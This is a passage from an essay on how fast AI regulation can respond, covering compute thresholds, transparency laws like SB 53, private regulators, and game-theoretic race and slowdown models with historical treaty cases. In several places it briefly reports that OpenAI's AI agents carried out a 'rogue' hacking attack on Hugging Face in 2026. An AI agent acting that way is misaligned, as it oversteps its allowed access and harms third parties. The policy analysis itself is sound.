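Courts usually rule too late to help. A large AIG shareholder sued over the 2008 rescue, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no right to take almost 80% of the company. The judge awarded no money because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue, and an appeals court threw out the claim in 2017. Many companies never sue. Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing when it received the order, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A company in that position has good reason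 to negotiate even if it thinks it would win in court.

Emergency powers can also outlive the emergency. Congress let the law behind America's export regulations expire in August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018, the law Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic. By contrast, Congress set an end date for the bank rescue, and the Treasury's power to make new commitments expired in October 2010. Congress also narrowed the Federal Reserve's lending power that year, so that it could no longer rescue a single company as it had rescued AIG.

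### Do authoritarian governments move faster?

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow writes that China's government could decide on a Monday to add a new AI model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. The essay then argues that democracies can speed up without giving up their checks. Enow gives no example of a rollout this fast in China, and a government that adopts AI quickly isn't necessarily quick to regulate it. Regulating a technology means issuing a rule, enforcing it and changing it when it stops working, and a government may be good at only one of these.

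China's chatbot rules, which agencies issued under existing laws, took effect about two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which required a new law. It is fairer to compare China with European agencies that already had the power to act. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, twelve days before China published its draft rules. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy protections.

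Full laws can take a long time in China too. An authoritarian state has fewer formal vetoes, but its ministries can still block each other. The government put an antimonopoly law on its agenda in 1994 but didn't pass it until 2007, partly because ministries disagreed about who would enforce it. A general AI law was on the government's legislative plan for 2023 and still hadn't passed at the end of 2025.

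Enforcement is more mixed. In November 2019 China limited children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed more than seven billion hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterward. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so this is a weak test, but officials cut the limit to three hours a week in 2021, which suggests they weren't satisfied with the results. The chatbot rules seem easier to enforce, since companies must register before they open a service to the public. By the end of 2024 regulators had registered 302 services. But the technical standard for testing chatbots came out six months after the rules took effect.

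Strong enforcement without independent review is also easy to abuse. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou used a COVID-19 app to stop a protest by people who couldn't withdraw their savings from local banks. They switched the health codes of 1,317 depositors to red, which kept them from traveling, although the depositors had no particular connection to the virus. The city punished five officials after a national outcry.

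Officials can change a bad rule quickly if they hear about the damage and are willing to admit the mistake. In December 2023, China's games regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and the two largest games companies lost tens of billions of dollars in market value within a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website a month later. The government had been much slower to give up its strict COVID-19 lockdowns. The lockdowns worked well against early variants, but officials kept them through most of 2022, even though the omicron variant was spreading too easily to contain. They dropped most of the restrictions that December, days after street protests in several cities. At that point, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot.

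## Can rules be written so that they keep up?

Officials could act against Anthropic within a day partly because they didn't have to publish a standard first. A published rule treats companies more evenly, but it can be out of date by the time anyone applies it. A recent example is a number in the main AI laws of Europe and the United States.

### How a compute threshold went out of date

Legislators who wanted to regulate only the most powerful AI models identified them with compute thresholds, legal triggers set at a fixed amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26. California's count includes computation used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,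 according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To reach California's threshold, one chip would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 70 million hours.

A company with 30,000 chips could finish the training in a little over three months. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $140 million, and training a model at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million.

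Compute was a sensible choice at the time. Models trained with more of it had generally been more capable, and a company can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spared small companies. When President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations in October 2023, no known model had reached that level.

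In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, so the size of a training run is now a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model above 10^26.

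A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could be exceptions that are still above the threshold. Outsiders can't check, because AI companies usually keep the relevant figures secret. This also weakens the laws, since regulators have to rely on each company's own calculations.

The difference matters because SB 53 attaches its main duties to particular models. A large company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework, but the framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only models above that threshold. A better model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt from all three. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models.

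When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point." Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The table shows how long a lower threshold might last, starting with an ability that takes 10^26 operations today and assuming that algorithms become three or six times as efficient each year.

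| Years from now | Compute needed at three times a year | Compute needed at six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A threshold of 10^25 would stop catching this ability after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

The lower number also covers more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's objection that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Many startups can already raise $14 million, and the price of computation keeps falling. So a fixed threshold can miss efficient new models while covering mediocre ones. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the change would probably affect his company more than most, because he believes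 it trains its models more efficiently.

The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law as algorithms and chips improve, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months (or six, if they ask for more time). It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but is as capable as those above it.

Only the California Legislature can change the compute threshold in *California SB 53* (2025), although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. In the law's findings, the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an agency to update the definition of covered models by regulation every year, according to the legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest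 and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Legislators could also regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that a law might apply to any developer that spends enough on AI research. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much for experiments. A spending test would therefore cover a company whose individual models had become cheap to train, but it could miss a small firm that had copied a leading model.

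### Leaving the details for later

A law can also leave out specific numbers and lists. The Digital Markets Act lists the services it covers, and the list doesn't mention chatbots. By contrast, in 1938 Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC has since used that ban against careless data security and fake online reviews. A broad standard shortens the decision stage of response lag because officials don't need a new law for each new product.

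A standard that leaves out details can take longer to implement, since companies may not know what it requires until someone fills them in. This delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Legislators often require officials to review the details of a rule at fixed intervals so that officials notice problems sooner, but this does little if nothing happens when an agency misses the deadline. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court had ordered a review.

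A sunset clause is stronger, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Legislators have to decide by a fixed date, and nobody can keep an outdated rule in force just by blocking changes. A short trial worked well for the stock market's circuit breakers, which regulators replaced with a better system within two years.

However, a sunset clause helps whoever wants the weakest rule. In the earlier example with five veto players, the law stood at 20 on a scale of strictness, and E, whose favorite was 10, blocked every increase. If the law expires and the default becomes 0, E will accept anything from 0 to 20. The other four prefer any of those laws to none. If E can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the new law will be at 10, half as strict as the old one. Even if one of the others makes the offer, the law can't be stricter than 20.

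Useful rules can also expire by accident. American security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the Senate left for its summer break.

### What happened in Britain's financial sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real customers while a regulator watches and sometimes relaxes a rule. This should help officials recognize problems sooner, before the product spreads. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known one in 2016, for financial firms. Tests usually lasted up to six months, and firms had to have safeguards for their customers. The FCA received 146 applications in the first year and accepted 50, of which 41 moved on to testing. About 90% of the firms in the first group that finished testing continued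 toward a wider launch.

Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements and three other economists studied whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in groups, so the economists could compare those already inside with similar firms that entered later or not at all. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterward, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%.

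The comparison with later entrants is useful because the FCA had judged those firms promising too. But the study measured investment, and a sandbox can attract investors without making anyone safer. Investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval. We can't tell from the results whether the FCA spotted dangers sooner or wrote better rules.

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up or join a sandbox for AI. A sandbox could work well for software that sorts job applicants, which a company can try out on a few hundred people. It is less suited to frontier models, because some of their harms would appear only after millions of people had used them, and others may appear before any customer has used them, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

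### Voluntary standards and lawsuits

Companies can sometimes agree on a voluntary standard in a few months, which shortens the decision stage. These standards work best when someone outside the industry insists on them. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products since the 1890s, and many American shops won't stock an appliance without a recognized safety mark.

AI companies face less outside pressure to keep their promises. In September 2026, the heads of the largest ones signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority responsibility for receiving reports or punishing anyone.

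Liability lets companies choose their own safeguards but makes them pay for the harm they cause. It can shorten the time needed to recognize a danger and decide how to respond, because the developer usually learns of the danger first and can act without waiting for a rule.

But the threat of a lawsuit is often too weak to make a company buy a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would remove a 2% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If victims have only a 40% chance of winning in court, the company expects to pay $8 million and has no financial reason to buy it. The same happens if victims are sure to win but the company has only $400 million, because 2% of that is also $8 million. Compulsory insurance could help when a company has too little money to cover the damage, though insurers would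 find it hard to price an accident that has never happened.

### Private regulators with a public license

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private firms to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would write detailed rules and inspect the company. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and revoke the licenses of those that did badly.

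Private regulators could shorten the time it takes to decide on rules and implement them. A private regulator could change its tests in a week, and it could pay enough to hire experts whom a government can't afford. But AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

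Results are also hard to check when disasters are rare. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe in a thousand years, and a private regulator carelessly allows ten times that risk. The chance of ten quiet years is still

0.99^10 ≈ 90%,

so the government would probably notice nothing for a decade. It would have to inspect the regulator's methods as well as its results, which takes much of the expertise that it had hoped to hire from outside.

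An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it matters who chooses and pays the inspectors. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants. For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

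American proposals on AI differ on who should choose the inspectors. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Developers would therefore choose their own inspectors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Four months is also a long interval, since Anthropic released at least three new models between June and September 2026. Kornbluh describes a bill in Congress from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have the government assign the testers. Amodei would accept either a public agency or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects.

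### What have the transparency laws revealed?

California chose a less demanding approach. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, called the first a liability law and the second a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The information should arrive quickly, because a company must publish its report on a new model by the day of release and report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report an incident when it takes effect in January 2027.

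The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, so most people will have to wait for an anonymized yearly summary.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, because disclosure gives legislators evidence for the next law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also supports mandatory transparency as the right first step when technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

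SB 53 failed its first big test because it didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. McCandlish blames its reliance on a compute threshold, but state officials said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires that someone is hurt or that there is a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

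Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. If the definition of an incident was the problem, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have fixed it.

OpenAI disclosed the attack even though SB 53 hadn't required it to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and sued it on November 16. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The disclosure therefore led to action within four months. Similarly, when Amodei moved from supporting disclosure laws to supporting binding rules, the main evidence he gave was the hacking ability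 of his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Research on older disclosure laws gives less support for disclosure than people often assume. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, and the case became a favorite example of how disclosure protects the public. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined it with better data and found the same drop in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, probably because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier numbers. Diners can at least read a grade and eat somewhere else, but a long safety framework is useful mainly to experts and officials, so somebody has to employ them to read it.

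### Could regulators use AI to work faster?

Software could read some of these documents. Nick Caputo, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could improve government agencies more generally. In his view, a bureaucracy is how a large society takes in information, reasons about it, makes decisions and remembers them, and AI could help with each task. It might also leave a clearer record of an agency's reasoning for outsiders to check.

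Faster reading and writing can save only part of the time, though. Suppose they take up half of a 48-month rulemaking, and AI makes them five times as fast. The rule then takes

24 + 24 ÷ 5 ≈ 29 months.

Even if AI did that half instantly, the rule would take 24 months, because officials would still have to wait for comments, negotiate and get approval.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, makes the more basic objection that Caputo describes what an agency could do with better tools but says too little about what its officials want. If they choose a policy for political reasons and write the justification afterward, AI will make the justification look better but won't change the policy.

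AI could also make public comments less useful. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Now anyone can produce one with almost no effort. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. If agencies respond by ignoring most comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write. That would be a loss, because almost all of the 52 government offices in a GAO survey said that comments had led to substantive changes in their rules.

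An early example fits Broughel's worry. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. In GAO's 2009 sample, the department's rules took about 18 months to reach the proposal stage. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that the rules only had to be good enough.

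Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do, though he agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary too. This could help if the checkers get the right documents. For example, software could compare an agency's official reasons with thousands of internal emails, but only if a judge or a law makes the agency hand over the emails.

### Rules that need a good agency

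Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, combines several of these tools in her November 2026 proposal. Congress would write the main duties into law, such as maintaining a working off switch for the most powerful models, reporting incidents and knowing who the customers are. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that a model met safety standards. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, and developers would be liable for foreseeable injuries.

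For the technical standards, she points to a framework from Senator Mark Kelly. NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level needs. It makes sense to give the two jobs to different people, because better algorithms might make a hazard level out of date but won't do the same to a duty to keep an off switch.

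Kornbluh's automatic default rules matter because six months is very short compared with the four years in GAO's sample. She borrows the idea from a 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. The threat of a total ban gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the EPA issued the last major set in May 1990, on the final deadline. A weak default would have given companies a reason to delay the agency instead.

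All of these designs leave important decisions for later, so they depend on the people who will make those decisions. Someone at the European Commission has to notice that 10^25 is the wrong number and persuade colleagues to change it, and someone has to repeat the private auditors' tests. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Ziosi and the co-authors want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. One co-author has since joined that office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

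Even a well-staffed agency may not be free to use its judgment. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets a president dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies without giving a reason. Under an adaptable law, an agency head might apply stricter rules to a new model within a few weeks, but a president who disliked the decision could replace that person just as quickly.

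## When do rivals gain by slowing down together?

Faster agencies and adaptable rules shorten the time a government takes to respond. In a coordinated slowdown, rival firms or states agree to limit how fast a technology advances, which gives the government more time. This raises E, the number of months before the technology becomes entrenched, in the condition K + D < E from Collingridge's dilemma. But a firm or country that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, so each wants to know that the others will slow down too.

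### Why both sides race

Two AI developers, North and South, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows each developer's score for each outcome, and higher numbers are better.

| | South slows | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North slows | 3 each | North 0, South 4 |
| North races | North 4, South 0 | 1 each |

If South slows, North gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If South races, North gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So North races whatever South does, and South reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

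The scores apply only if both rivals would rather slow down together than race together. If the technology carries little risk and would cure diseases sooner, they may both prefer to race, and then they have nothing to negotiate.

The dilemma also depends on how badly the loser does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most important tasks. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If one country rushes while the other takes care, the careful one wins with probability x, which is less than half. Rushing against a careful rival therefore gains a country

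(0.5 − x)(A − B)

on average, but it costs both countries c in added danger. With x = 0.3, A = 10 and B = 4, the gain is 1.2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever c is below 1.2. If the loser can soon buy or copy the technology, B might rise to 9. The gain then falls to 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to make care the best reply to care.

### When racing could end in disaster

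Now let racing cause a disaster with probability p, whether one side races or both do. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and slowing is the best reply to a rival who slows if

3 > 4(1 − p), or p > 25%.

Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because 1 − p is more than 0. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both slow and one in which both race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. North no longer gains by racing when South slows, but it still needs to trust South not to race.

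North's best choice depends on how much it trusts South to slow. If North thinks South will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q and racing is worth (1 − p)(1 + 3q), so North should slow if q is greater than (1 − p) ÷ (3p).

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing alone | Trust needed before slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

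Just above 25%, a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race.

The threshold is lower if a disaster is worse than losing. If disaster scores −16 instead of 0, racing alone is worth 4 − 20p, and the threshold drops to 5%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and argues that a 10% chance of doom is enough to make a pause stable if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold again.

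AI executives sometimes talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each would cooperate if the others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms, each of which can stop permanently. If each firm can immediately detect that the other has stopped, they race only up to a definite limit, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and stop too. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

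North and South are equals, but real rivals often aren't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that two countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. When one is ahead, the leader may be frightened enough to pause, and the laggard may then see a chance to overtake. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain for unequal rivals in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

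### How soon must someone notice cheating?

Even without a risk of disaster, rivals can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Let North and South play the original game every month, and let δ (delta) be the weight each gives to next month compared with this one. Each promises to slow down until it finds the other cheating, and to race forever after that. If a cheater goes unnoticed for L months, it gets 4 in each of those months and 1 in every month afterward. Keeping the promise brings 3 every month, which is at least as good if

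3 ≥ 4(1 − δ^L) + δ^L, or δ^L ≥ 1/3.

If δ is 0.9, someone must detect the cheating within about ten months. If δ is 0.8, the limit is just under five.

Faster markets lower δ, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the contest will still be open next month. If the technology advances twice as fast, one month brings as much change as two did before. A δ of 0.9 then becomes 0.9², or 0.81, and the time available for detection falls from ten months to five. Inspections every six months would no longer be frequent enough. METR estimates that the recent speedup at Anthropic is close to a doubling.

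Response time counts too. If North discovers the cheating after three months but needs six more to restart its own research, L is nine.

The threat of future racing also works only if the game continues. Abraham and colleagues point out that it may end as soon as one country builds the decisive system, leaving the loser no chance to retaliate. In their repeated version of the game, countries cooperate more easily if the final breakthrough is unlikely in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

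Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, combine risk with delay. Two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger begins when AI gets ahead of safety. For example, let safety advance at half the firms' top speed, and let a year of racing raise a firm's own profits by about 20% and cut its rival's by about 10%. If the danger is a constant risk per year, the model gives these results:

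| Yearly risk once AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They can't keep to a safe pace |
| 5% to 10% | A safe pace, if hidden progress comes to light soon enough |
| Above 10% | A safe pace, however long progress stays hidden |

So secrecy matters most when the risk is moderate. If safety research accelerates to 80% of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping pace with safety. But when progress stays hidden for a while, racing together remains a stable outcome at every level of risk, so a high risk makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

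### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

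A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but it also takes a bigger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, these effects balance when

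safety = μ ÷ (e × number of teams),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With ten teams instead of five, each takes half as many precautions. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

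Information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak accepts low safety for a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. Friendlier teams take fewer risks. With enmity at 0.5, the risk among five fully informed teams falls from 67% to 45%.

Armstrong and colleagues themselves found exceptions. Adding teams can make the race slightly safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

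Later models weaken the claim about information. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then take fewer safety risks, while those who learn that they are close take more. The first effect is usually larger, so the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. This matters for agreements with inspections, because inspectors who check for cheating may also reveal who is ahead.

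Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. A competition authority that breaks up a dominant AI company could therefore lower prices but raise existential risk. Rivals' hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

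None of these models can estimate how likely a disaster is, and all of them leave out domestic politics. Historical cases include domestic politics, but there are few of them.

### Battleships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It let the United States and Britain keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building any more of these ships for ten years.

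Any of the five countries could cheat, and the treaty had no provision for inspectors. But a battleship took years to build in a large dockyard, so foreign naval officers and journalists would have noticed an extra one. It was easier to lie about a smaller ship's weight. Italy built cruisers well above the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons, and the British found out when one, the *Gorizia*, put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

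The treaty also left navies legal substitutes for battleships. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those until a second treaty capped them for the three largest navies in 1930. The United States and Japan converted some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Carriers mattered more than battleships in the next war, so slowing battleship construction had helped advance the ships that replaced them.

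The Washington Naval Treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because anyone was caught cheating. Japan's navy had come to resent its smaller share, and after the invasion of Manchuria in 1931 the government cared less about good relations with the other powers. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built, hidden behind screens.

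### Nuclear tests, 1958–1963

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. The United States and Britain halted theirs that autumn, when talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too. The three governments stopped testing without signing anything or agreeing to inspections.

Aircraft could detect an atmospheric test by collecting radioactive dust, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. American scientists calculated that a huge cavern could muffle a much larger test. During the pause, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT, which the US government didn't count as tests.

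Again, the pause ended openly. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union said it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. It had prepared in secret, and the United States hadn't prepared nearly as well. The Americans resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. They knew about the first Soviet test almost at once, so L here was nearly all response time.

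The next agreement covered only what each side could check from outside. Negotiators had argued for years about on-site inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided this dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while allowing them underground.

Underground testing helped preserve the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since weapons laboratories could keep working and the public no longer had to fear fallout from American and Soviet tests. It also meant that the treaty hardly slowed the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither was strong enough to make the superpowers give up the treaty.

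### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those involving animal viruses. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in 1976.

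Any laboratory with the right materials could have broken the pause, and nobody inspected the laboratories. But academic biologists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, which would have revealed the violation to their colleagues and funding agencies. They also had plenty of other experiments to do, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed it.

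The incentives changed once researchers could make money from the work. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, and the press reported the story a few months later. The pause also did not restrain people who did not want to publish. While Western biologists were debating safety at Asilomar, the Soviet government was setting up a large secret program to use the new methods in biological weapons.

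AI companies are more like the insulin team than the scientists of 1974. They can profit from a better model without publishing how they made it, and can use it internally without telling anyone it exists.

### The ozone layer, 1987 to the present

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the most successful of the four. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop production almost completely by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1991, money from a special fund. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

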